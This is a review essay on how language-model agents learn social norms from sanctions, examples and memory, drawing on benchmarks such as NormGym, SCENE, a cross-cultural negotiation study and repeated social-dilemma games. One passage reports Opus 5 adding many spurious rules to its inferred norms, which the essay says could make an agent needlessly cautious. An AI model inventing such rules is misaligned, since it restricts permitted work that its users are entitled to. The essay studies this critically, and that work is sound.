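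The final beliefs contained many rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm, of which 43% were spurious and another 29% merely restated its instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several areas to avoid. The extra rules evidently did little harm to its score, since it did best overall, but in an office they could make an agent needlessly cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

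The strongest models seem better than the debate modules at telling a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always using the same door. The model kept its perfect score on six norms. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door, and in one of those it took the other agents' habitual pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. The test was fairly easy because it used only norms that the model had already mastered.

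### Holding on to a first guess

Models also stick with early guesses when no community is involved. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Most models mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, so their tests seldom revealed that the guess was wrong. Two prompting methods helped, one telling the model to try the opposite of its last example in some respect and the other making it track the rule and its complement together. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

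In games with unfamiliar rules, *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that agents repeated themselves more than college students did. Successive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, while agents did so 22% of the time. *Failing to Explore* (2026) likewise describes models that commit to an initial idea and struggle to revise it.

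A NormGym agent has some reason not to test its own guess by breaking the supposed norm, because it loses 20 points if the norm is real. But it can watch other agents break the supposed norm without penalty. The prompt instructs the model to state its best hypothesis and its confidence, but not to look for counterexamples. It would be easy to try adding a question about whether anyone has done what the supposed norm forbids without being sanctioned. Results from number puzzles suggest this would help, but the evidence is indirect because the rules in those puzzles weren't norms.

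### Whether ten steps are too few

Li and colleagues did not test other memory lengths, so we can judge the effect of the ten-step window only indirectly. In the run with the wrong belief, there were 173 contrary moves in 56 steps, or about three per step. A ten-step window would have covered around 30 of them at any time, and a longer window would only have added more contrary moves.

The information missing from the records may matter more than how far back they go. The records list the other agents' positions, but not their groups or whether they were sanctioned. From the records alone, the model couldn't have known that a recorded move broke its supposed rule and went unpunished. It would have had to notice this in the current picture, and it had many chances to do so. This case therefore looks mainly like a failure to check a belief against visible evidence, made worse by incomplete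 records.

The results by norm family don't clearly show that the short window caused the failures either. Ten of the eleven procedure norms can be seen within ten steps, and the shape of a full queue is visible in a single picture, yet Opus 5 still failed about half of the tests on procedure and a third of those on queues. A short window should hurt more when the evidence is spread out, as when an agent has to see members of three groups leave before it can tell which door belongs to which. Opus 5 was weakest on allocation norms, as this would predict, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on those than on queues.

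A longer window doesn't always help, even when the agent uses the evidence. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) had two agents develop a code for eight objects through repeated guessing. With 64 possible signals and memory of only recent rounds, accuracy was 50%, 34%, 52% and 52% for windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Agents that also kept a private notebook reached 94% with a window of ten. With 25 possible signals, a longer window did help, up to 20 rounds. The experiment used one small model and a single run per setting, and it studied a convention between two partners without sanctions. The NormGym agent's written belief is already something like the notebook.

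A written belief can also preserve a mistake. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) compared models that saw their full history with models that saw only a belief they kept rewriting. In guessing games and a troubleshooting task, the models with only a belief generally did worse, by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models corrected an error once an observation contradicted it, but they caught it sooner with a full history. NormGym's agent falls between the two, with a belief and ten steps of history. A complete log that included everyone's sanctions might therefore help the agent recover in some of the runs that went wrong early.

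The choice of memory can greatly affect a strong model's performance. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model played unfamiliar games whose rules it had to discover. It scored 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning state between calls and compacted long conversations. NormGym's tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Given the ARC-AGI-3 result, the best models could probably now score well above 55.3% on NormGym, at least with a better memory. It is less clear that they would learn more from other agents' sanctions, because ARC-AGI-3 has no community to watch.

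### Training the weights

If fixed weights were the whole problem, training them should help a good deal. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The training was meant to teach the general skill of working out a norm, because during testing the weights were fixed again and the model had to learn each new norm through interaction.

The best results came from training the model both to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Joint success on the held-out norms rose from 0.0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 tests. The model improved more at judging other agents' moves when shown episodes governed by norms it had not trained on, from 53.4% correct before training to 83.6% after. But in the live runs, watching other agents still barely changed its beliefs.

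Memory may have contributed to this result, which the paper treats as a failure to transfer the skill. The training examples include the full history of the episode so far, with the sanctions observed. In a live run, the benchmark's usual memory holds ten steps and omits sanctions on other agents, so the model may have learned to use evidence that was no longer available. Giving the trained model the full history in a live run would show how much this matters. A larger model might also transfer the skill better.

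Li and colleagues also tried training each norm directly into the weights. For each norm, they trained a small neural network from scratch by reinforcement learning for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Joint success was 8.0% with one type of network and 12.7% with another. Without penalties, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent over half of their steps waiting, apparently because standing still safely avoided sanctions. These were basic learners with no general knowledge, so a better method might do well. Still, trainable weights alone are clearly not enough, either for acquiring the skill of inferring norms or for learning a particular norm from its sanctions.

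### Norms in group chats

SCENE, the group-chat test by Jacniacki and Bilski from May 2026, puts models in a more familiar setting. Its 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For instance, one group responds to bad news with dark humour and another with sympathy, so a model that always behaves the same way can't do well in both. The other participants follow the norm and respond to violations with anything from corrective emoji to open criticism, but nobody tells the model that there is a norm. Each chat lasts at most eight turns and stays in the model's context throughout, so a short context window can't explain the failures.

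After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, while the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1, did so 57.6% of the time. Jacniacki and Bilski also found signs that the two strongest models learned from other people's example. The more often others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, the smaller the share of its later actions that broke it. The correlation was −0.33 for Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the four open-weight models.

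This correlation may not contradict NormGym, where examples of compliance taught the models almost nothing, because it could arise without any learning. A model that happens to be inclined to comply in a particular chat will tend to make its first mistake late, after many demonstrations, and to make few mistakes afterwards. This can't be the full explanation unless it somehow applies only to the stronger models, but it makes the correlation hard to interpret.

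Familiarity probably explains more of the difference. A model has already learned chat norms such as giving short answers, so an example only has to indicate which one applies. That may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well on the chat norms of Winiarek and colleagues once given a hint, but scored only 24.0% in NormGym, even though it had sanctions, examples and an explicit instruction to find the norm. The two tests differ in other ways, including NormGym's reliance on pictures, but NormGym's arbitrary norms are an obvious source of difficulty.

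Models comply less when the group's norm conflicts with their habits. Averaged over the six models in SCENE, compliance was 99.3% when the group used informal address but 64.3% when it used formal address. Models also complied more often when the group expected long answers (91.3%) than when it expected short ones (81.7%). Jacniacki and Bilski interpret this as default behaviour overriding the local norm, much as the theory of appropriateness would predict for norms stored in the weights. The models may instead have failed to notice the norm, which is hard to rule out because they never state what they think it is. Asking them for a belief at each turn, as NormGym does, would help distinguish these explanations.

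## Carrying norms from one conversation to the next

The NormGym agent carried one short text about the norm from its learning run into its tests. An agent at work has to add to its notes after each encounter and find the right note before the next. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) gave six small models this task. Their setting resembles the office assistant's because the agent learns from other people's disapproval.

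### Refusals and scores as sanctions

The agent talks to a partner from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia and tries to get something from them, such as a contract. Gemma 4 31B plays the partner. Its instructions list one or three norms, depending on the scenario, and it may agree only if the agent has followed all of them. Otherwise it refuses or deflects, and it may turn cold. It must never correct the agent or hint at a norm.

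A session lasts at most four turns. Gemma 4 31B then judges the transcript against the list of norms. It gives a score of 1 if the agent showed all of them, 0 if it left something out, and −1 if it committed any faux pas. Liu and colleagues call this a social reputation score, but the partners never see it, so a bad score doesn't affect how the next partner treats the agent. Neither the refusal nor the score identifies which norm the agent broke. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) takes up this weakness of ratings by studying gossip among language-model agents, because comments in words can carry context and norms that a number leaves out.

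In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents handle bank customers' requests and write down a lesson after each one, which they kept for later tasks. Fuller feedback helped, as it did with the critiques that Yen and colleagues tested. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with memory when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when also given the correct actions after a failure. All three researchers work at The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

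The 1,264 scenarios in the cultural study are based on documented real-world norms, and Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the settings and characters. People from the five cultures checked 100 scenarios and judged 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotyping. Using real norms makes the test more lifelike than the café with its zigzag queues, but the agent may already know the answer.

### One norm in two kinds of memory

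In one scenario, the agent plays an orchard manager in New Zealand who wants a long-term freight and cold-storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director. Wilson is easygoing in conversation but precise about business. One of her three norms is that people may be casual in meetings but are direct about what they expect. The scenario and the steps below come from the paper, while the dialogue and notes are invented for illustration.

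In the first session, the agent takes Wilson's banter as a cue to be casual and suggests sorting out the volumes later. She becomes less friendly and declines, and the judge gives a score of −1.

With *session-level memory*, the agent now reads the whole transcript, its existing norms for this scenario, and how its reputation has changed. It writes new norms

N_t = R(τ_t, x_t, Δr_t)

where τ_t is the transcript, x_t the setting, Δr_t the change in reputation, and R a call to the agent's own model. The prompt asks for general rules. If the reputation has fallen, the agent should name the expectation it breached, and leave out the breach itself. So "I was vague about volumes" should become something like "A relaxed tone does not excuse vague terms." The harness stores this sentence under the scenario.

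Before each session, an embedding model turns the scenario's description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The harness compares two scenarios with vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. It copies the norms from the two most similar scenarios above a set threshold into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. When the agent meets Wilson again, the same scenario is always one of the matches, so the agent reads its note from the earlier meeting, perhaps with another from a meeting with a wool buyer, and opens with costs and volumes. If it also respects her other two norms, she agrees and it scores 1.

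*Turn-level memory* lets the agent use what it learns within the same session. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a system in *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) that tracks the person an agent is talking to. Before every reply, the agent updates its record of what its partner believes, wants and intends. It keeps the partner's intentions only for the session, but saves beliefs and desires to the memory store, and the harness retrieves them in the same way as the norms. After Wilson's cool answer, the agent could record that she wants practical figures and supply them in its next turn. With session-level memory, it would have to wait until the next meeting. Correcting the mistake sooner may not improve the score, though, because one faux pas anywhere in the session earns −1.

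### Scores over repeated episodes

The agent worked through 50 scenarios per culture in each of three episodes, in a new random order each time. The table gives average scores over the five cultures and three runs. In the last two columns, the first number is for episode 1 and the second is for episodes 2 and 3 together. The column before them is for a method without memory, in which the agent writes a sentence about its goal and the applicable norms before each reply.

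| Model | No memory | Reasoning about norms | Turn-level memory | Session-level memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.01 → −0.01 | −0.02 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.01 → 0.00 | −0.17 → 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.06 → 0.00 | −0.07 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.24 → −0.23 | −0.14 → −0.03 |
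| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.24 → −0.23 | −0.13 → −0.06 |

All six models performed best with session-level memory. Its advantage over no memory was statistically significant for every model (p = 0.002 for Llama 3.2 3B and lower for the rest), as was the improvement from the first episode to the later ones (p ≤ 0.0094). With turn-level memory, only Qwen3 4B improved significantly between episodes, and both Llama models did worse than with no memory.

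Most of the gain came the second time the agent met a scenario. A test for a steady upward trend over the three episodes was significant for four of the six models, but the third episode did not reliably add to the gain. The improvement lasted in a longer run, where Gemma 4 E4B rose from 0.21 in episode 1 to 0.35 in episode 5 (p = 0.0026) and averaged about 0.33 over episodes 2 to 5.

The scores are still low. If no session scored 0, an average of 0.34 would mean that the agent committed a faux pas in a third of sessions. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, scored higher without memory and also improved with it, from 0.18 to 0.31. All the models did best with New Zealand norms, and most did worst with Chinese and Japanese ones. But memory helped Gemma 4 E4B most with Chinese and Japanese norms, raising its score for Japan from −0.05 to 0.23.

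Liu and colleagues also ran the conversations in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, while keeping the setting and the prompt for writing norms in English. Session-level memory raised Gemma 4 E4B from 0.12 to 0.33 and Qwen3 8B from −0.15 to −0.06. Both differences were significant, but the upward trends were not.

It is a little surprising that such small models gained at all. Liu and colleagues took the idea for their session-level memory from *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), in which models kept a running sheet of problem-solving tips. The smaller models in that study gained little, because they found few correct solutions to record and struggled to refine what they had stored. Nobody told those models whether their answers were right, so the reputation score may explain the gains here, but the tasks were also very different.

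### Why one update per session worked better

Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify local noise. A partner's short reply after one turn is ambiguous, and a model that has to interpret it immediately may record a passing mood as a lasting belief. At the end of the session, the agent can compare that reply with everything that followed and with the score. To address a similar concern, Tablan and colleagues let their agent save lessons only after the task has ended, so that confident mistakes made midway don't get into the store.

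The two memories differ in content as well as speed. Session-level memory stores general norms, while turn-level memory stores one person's beliefs and desires, which are less likely to apply to anyone else. The prompt for writing norms includes instructions for using a drop in reputation, while the turn-level prompt has none and instructs the agent to rely only on the latest exchange. The agent can remove a mistaken belief from turn-level memory only by overwriting it. Dai and colleagues' original version could retract entries, and it made a change only when the model's stated confidence in that change was high enough.

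In episode 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.24 with turn-level memory, compared with −0.13 without memory. The store held little at that point that could have misled it, so the more likely cause is that filling in a structured record of the partner's mind and writing a reply in one go may be too much for the model. Qwen3 8B scored −0.01 with turn-level memory in episode 1, far above its −0.17 without memory, and then stayed there. Reasoning about the partner seems to have improved its score straight away, while the stored beliefs added almost nothing later.

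Some kinds of memory work better with more frequent updates. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that had to keep track of facts about a user, such as preferences and plans that change over time. When the harness updated the store a quarter as often, the memory score fell from 0.291 to 0.233, and the assistants more often failed to recall facts they had known earlier. There is little reason to delay storing a fact like a new job, which a user can state fully in one sentence. Waiting makes more sense for a norm, because the agent has to work it out from several reactions.

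The results therefore support writing general norms after the session, when the outcome is known, but they don't establish that the slower pace caused the improvement. Testing that would require giving both memories the same norm-writing prompt and varying only when it runs.

### Recall or a learned norm

Wilson's second meeting with the agent has the same setting, goal and three norms as the first, and the agent always gets back the note it wrote about her. The agent could therefore improve just by recalling what went wrong in the first meeting, much as the office assistant might learn where to post one report and nothing about any other.

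This would still be useful because a lot of work is repetitive. Tablan and colleagues defend their use of repeated tasks partly on these grounds. They also argue that their agents did more than look up answers, since the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and the agent must recognise that a rule applies. The same is true of Wilson. But a norm is supposed to cover a whole class of behaviour, so a situation the agent has never met is a better test.

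Liu and colleagues ran this test with the two models that had improved most. They gave the agent the norms written during the repeated sessions and tested it on held-out scenarios. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.12 higher than without memory, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.06 higher. Their gains on repeated scenarios had been 0.21 and 0.18, so a little over half of the improvement carried over for Gemma and a third for Qwen. Qwen showed no gain in the Saudi scenarios.

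The paper gives no significance test for these figures. If each of the 1,014 remaining scenarios ran once with the notes and once without, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.04. Gemma's gain would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen's could be.

The first episode gives a rough check, because the agent has no note on the current scenario yet but may be able to retrieve one from a similar scenario. Averaged over the six models, session-level memory scored only 0.02 higher than no memory in episode 1. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.06 higher with memory, and Qwen3 8B scored the same. Because the scenarios come in random order, the most similar one has already appeared only about half the time, so Gemma's 0.06 fits well with its later 0.12. In the banking study, first attempts were also about as successful with memory as without, even though the store was filling up with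 lessons from other tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having little in common.

Even a real gain in new scenarios might not come from learning. A note about Japanese business manners could prompt the model to use information about Japan already in its weights. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *CultureForest*, the source of many of the norms, that models often fail to use such knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B picked the culturally appropriate option in 80.8% of multiple-choice questions, but when it had to judge each option separately, it got all of them right only 27.3% of the time.

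The condition in which agents reasoned about norms before replying helps separate these explanations, because it reminds the model of norms without giving it notes. The reminder had no effect on Gemma 4 E4B, which suggests that the content of Gemma's notes mattered. It raised Qwen3 8B's score by 0.13 on the repeated scenarios, twice the gain from notes on new scenarios, so a reminder could account for all of Qwen's transfer. Notes from the wrong culture would be a better control.

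Liu and colleagues also tested norms that general knowledge would get wrong. They reversed part of each of 15 norms, so that "pay respect to seniors" became "pay respect to children", and removed every mention of a culture. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with session-level memory. This gain is larger than any on the real norms, and the model can't have achieved it by recalling a real country's customs. These norms are the closest in the study to arbitrary ones, and the result is encouraging, but with 15 scenarios the upward trend across episodes was not significant (p = 0.14).

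### Notes on the right topic

Liu and colleagues compared the written norms with the true ones by embedding both and measuring their similarity. The written norms were clearly closer to the true ones than randomly paired norms from the same culture were. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger and smaller models wrote norms about equally close to the true ones, but the larger Gemma model scored much higher than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the smaller models can infer norms but have trouble acting on them.

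Embedding similarity is a weak basis for this conclusion because it mostly reflects topic. "Pay respect to seniors" and "pay respect to children" would probably score as quite similar. One true norm was that a Japanese host commonly gives a short greeting speech before turning to business. Gemma 4 E4B wrote that respect for the host's pacing comes before eagerness to start the discussion. This is sensible advice about the right part of the meeting, but an agent that followed it might still not expect the speech. The larger model's notes may have been better in ways the measure doesn't capture.

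Some evidence suggests that the quality of notes matters a lot. In the banking study, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used notes written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. With its own notes, it had reached 23.7% by its fourth attempt. Sonnet's notes also covered more tasks that Sonnet had solved, so better writing is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues used a more direct method in NormGym. They gave the model the true norm, and most of its failures disappeared. Doing the same with Wilson's three norms would show how much of the remaining trouble lies in acting on them.

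### One model as partner and judge

Because Gemma 4 31B plays both the partner and the judge, it may misread a norm the same way in both roles. An agent that adapts to the partner's misreading would then score well and record the misreading as a norm. Two people checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and accepted 91.7%, compared with 73.3% when Qwen3 32B played both roles. The five Gemma verdicts they rejected were each off by one or two points, which would move the average by 0.08 to 0.17 if all five erred in the same direction. That is about the size of the gains between episodes. Errors would have to favour the later episodes to produce those gains, and there is no particular reason to think they did. Using a judge from another model family would be an easy safeguard against shared misreadings.

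The partner also sometimes revealed norms, despite its instructions. Using GPT-6 Luna to look for leaks, Liu and colleagues found that the partner's dialogue had revealed a norm in 8.3% of 60 successful sessions. Memory makes such leaks more serious because the agent can write down what it was told and use it in every later episode.

Real partners would be harder to learn from in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people who took their place, and found that the simulators were more cooperative and gave more favourable ratings. Wilson's instructions prevent her from being too cooperative, but they make her unusually consistent. She refuses every time the agent misses a norm. A real director might overlook a newcomer's slip, or turn down a polite and precise offer because the price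 was too high, so the agent would have to work out which refusals were sanctions.

### A store that never fills up

The experiment leaves out most of what could go wrong with a note between sessions. Liu and colleagues excluded deletion and compression to study learning on its own. The harness keeps norms for only 250 practised scenarios and always finds the right ones when a scenario repeats. The agent can revise its norms after each session, but only three to five times. Even so, Liu and colleagues suspect that some revisions made the norms less useful, and that this is why the third episode added so little.

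Only the new scenarios properly test retrieval, because there the harness has to choose notes by how similar their settings are. This works well for norms that apply to one kind of occasion, such as a business meeting in New Zealand, but less well for the office assistant's rule about channels. If the assistant is about to post a travel plan, the harness may fill both places in the prompt with notes about earlier travel plans.

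## Longer records of past defections and less cooperation

Several of the agents described so far might have done better with a longer record of the past. The newcomer in the debates lost its early examples after ten debates, and the NormGym agent kept only ten steps. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the cultural study) tested this by varying how many past rounds of a game an agent could see. In most cases, agents that saw more rounds cooperated less. The games have no stated norm, so applying the result to norms is an inference, but they show how agents react to a long record of other players' bad conduct.

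### Up to eighty rounds of history

The four games are social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does worse if they all do. In the Public Goods Game, three players receive one point each per round, and each player either puts the point into a shared pool or keeps it. The pool then grows by half, and all three share it equally. If k players contribute, the payoffs for the round are

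contributor: 1.5k/3 = 0.5k

keeper: 1 + 0.5k

If all three players contribute, each gets 1.5 points. If one of them keeps their point instead, that player gets 2 and the others get 1 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 1. Keeping the point, called defecting, always raises a player's own score by half a point and lowers each other player's score by half a point.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 300. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players do best together if both claim the highest of four amounts, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect.

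Liu and colleagues used seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and all the players in a game ran on the same model. In the prompt, they told each player to maximise its own long-run total, said there was a 99% chance of another round, and asked for brief reasoning before the choice. The prompt also listed the last h rounds, with everyone's choices and the player's own payoff, where h was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. They ran each combination three times, for up to 500 rounds each.

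As in the newcomer's record of debates, each new round replaces the oldest, and the harness doesn't summarise or search the record. Eighty of these short lines take up perhaps two or three thousand tokens, so the context window was never close to full.

### Cooperation rises and then falls

The table gives average cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

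| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
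| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

When agents saw no history, cooperation was below 50% in 24 of the 28 combinations, which makes sense because they had no past conduct to respond to. Showing them two past rounds raised cooperation in all 28. As the record grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of them, a decline Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. They cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memories also made people cooperate less.

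Even a short record can reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 84.9% with a three-round record to 36.2% with a five-round one, which was most of its total decline. The 18 declines vary a lot in size, and Mistral-7B's rate fell only three percentage points in the Trust Game. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the Traveler's Dilemma went up and down as the record grew, and its runs differed so much that three are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

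Nine of the other ten combinations cooperated at least 95% of the time, but only when two or more past rounds were visible. The tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, fell to 90.2% with ten rounds and recovered to 98.3% with eighty. Liu and colleagues' description of all ten as cooperating at least 95% of the time at every history length is therefore inaccurate. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation stayed steady in one game and collapsed in another, so the decline doesn't reflect a general inability to handle a longer record.

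Liu and colleagues suggest that one player makes a stray defection, the other retaliates, and both defections remain in the record the players see. If each of two players defected by mistake in 1% of rounds, for example, a two-round record would contain at least one mistake about 4% of the time, and an eighty-round record about 80% of the time.

A long record also makes it harder to restore cooperation. Two rounds of mutual cooperation replace all of a two-round record but only a fortieth of an eighty-round one. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the Trust Game is consistent with this. When it could see two rounds, it switched to cooperating to try to break a run of defections. In round 256, with eighty rounds visible, it decided to keep defecting on the grounds that its partner always defected. The partner, another copy of Gemma, may well have been reasoning the same way.

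### Four tests of the cause

Longer prompts can make models less accurate, but prompt length can't be the main cause of the decline. Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds of the Trust Game in the prompt but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 3.4% to 36.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, even though the number of rounds in the prompt was the same. With forty real rounds, most of the gain disappeared for most models.

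All five models in this test also cooperated more when they saw two real rounds and 78 invented rounds of good conduct than when they saw only two real rounds. A model that just continued the pattern it saw would behave in much the same way, without any grudge over past defections. Some results with a single visible round look like this kind of continuation. For example, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100% of the time in two games and almost never in the other two.

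The models' written reasoning doesn't clearly show a grudge either. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with eighty rounds visible as with two, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became less common, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. But agents that cooperate less will write less about cooperation, so the drop in cooperation may have caused the change in vocabulary.

The second test removed the written reasoning and asked for the action alone. With eighty rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, equal in seven and lower in four. The largest difference was in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good without reasoning and contributed 53.0% of the time with it. Reasoning often makes the decline worse, but the decline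 doesn't depend on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% without written reasoning. That case is less clear because the GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, and an instruction to print only the action may not have stopped them from reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then gave the players unequal memories. In the Trust Game, one player saw two past rounds and the other saw eighty. For all five models tested, the player with the short memory cooperated more. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 32.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the player with the long memory. Their partners' behavior can't explain this gap, because the player with the long memory had the more cooperative partner. Their roles might explain some of it, since the game's payoffs depend on the role and the player with the short memory was always Player 1.

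The Public Goods Game has no such roles, and its results were mixed. When one player with a short memory joined two with long memories, the short-memory player contributed far more than the others in groups running GPT-OSS-20B (37.7% against 5.0%) and Mistral-7B, but the gap was small or absent with the other three models. Liu and colleagues also argue that a single player with a long memory lowers the whole group's contributions. This happened with GPT-OSS-20B, but with Llama-4-Scout, replacing two of the three short memories with long ones raised the group's contributions from 82.6% to 90.1%.

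In the last test, Liu and colleagues changed Mistral-7B's weights by training it on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rates in the four games rose from between 16.6% and 85.3% to at least 95.9%, so even a small model can cooperate when given a long record.

It is less clear that looking ahead caused the change. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their reasoning, regardless of the action chosen, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. They point out that it also cooperated in three games it had not trained on. According to their appendix, however, the cooperative action in two of those games has the same label, A0, as in the training examples. Only the Traveler's Dilemma uses a different label, and some runs of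 that game still collapsed into defection. Training a model on equally cooperative examples that don't look ahead would provide a useful comparison. Testing the trained model against a player who keeps defecting would also help, because an agent that cooperates regardless isn't learning from anyone's conduct.

### Punishment in public goods games

In the games of Liu and colleagues, an agent can punish a defector only by defecting, so the record shows two defections but not which one was the punishment. Economists avoid this problem by adding a separate punishment stage to the public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeats a well-known experiment of this type with language models.

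Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In the punishment condition, players saw one another's contributions and could then anonymously pay one token to remove three from someone else. Teo's players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the human experiments, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. In Teo's experiments, it lowered them by 0.25 tokens for the smallest model, 0.51 for the largest, and between 1.97 and 2.32 for the other four.

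These figures come from prompts that used the word "deduction" for the punishment. Teo also tried other words for the same penalty, and changing the word changed the results by more than adding punishment had. With "fee", the 7B model ended at 16.0 tokens, slightly above the 15.6 it reached without punishment. With "points", the 14B model ended at 5.9, compared with 12.5 without punishment. The results therefore don't show a consistent benefit from punishment.

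The agents may not have known that anyone had punished them. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt. The prompts that ask for a contribution show each past round's contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not the punishments it received, and they don't mention that players can punish one another. In the appendix's example, an agent put in 12 tokens while the others put in 10, 14 and 8, and it earned 25.6. If two punishment points had reduced this to 19.6, the agent would have had to work out what it should have earned, notice that six tokens were missing and guess why. People in the original experiments knew about the punishment stage. Teo also found almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and giving it in the next, and interprets this as a lack of retaliation. One would also expect this result if the agents couldn't see the punishment.

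Even a clear record might have misled the agents. With the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, players who contributed more were punished more, so an agent that learned from its punishments would have learned to contribute less. The 32B model mostly punished low contributors. Teo treats this pattern as tentative because it varied with the wording and model size.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found something similar with a wider range of small open models and a memory of five rounds. The option to punish lowered final contributions by up to 53% of the endowment in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished.

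Other models have done much better in games with sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven copies of a model choose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without. Agents could see the previous five rounds and the sanctions others had given. Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in the original experiment. But it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded, so its success is weak evidence about punishment. An early reasoning model, o1-mini, contributed only 5.4 tokens.

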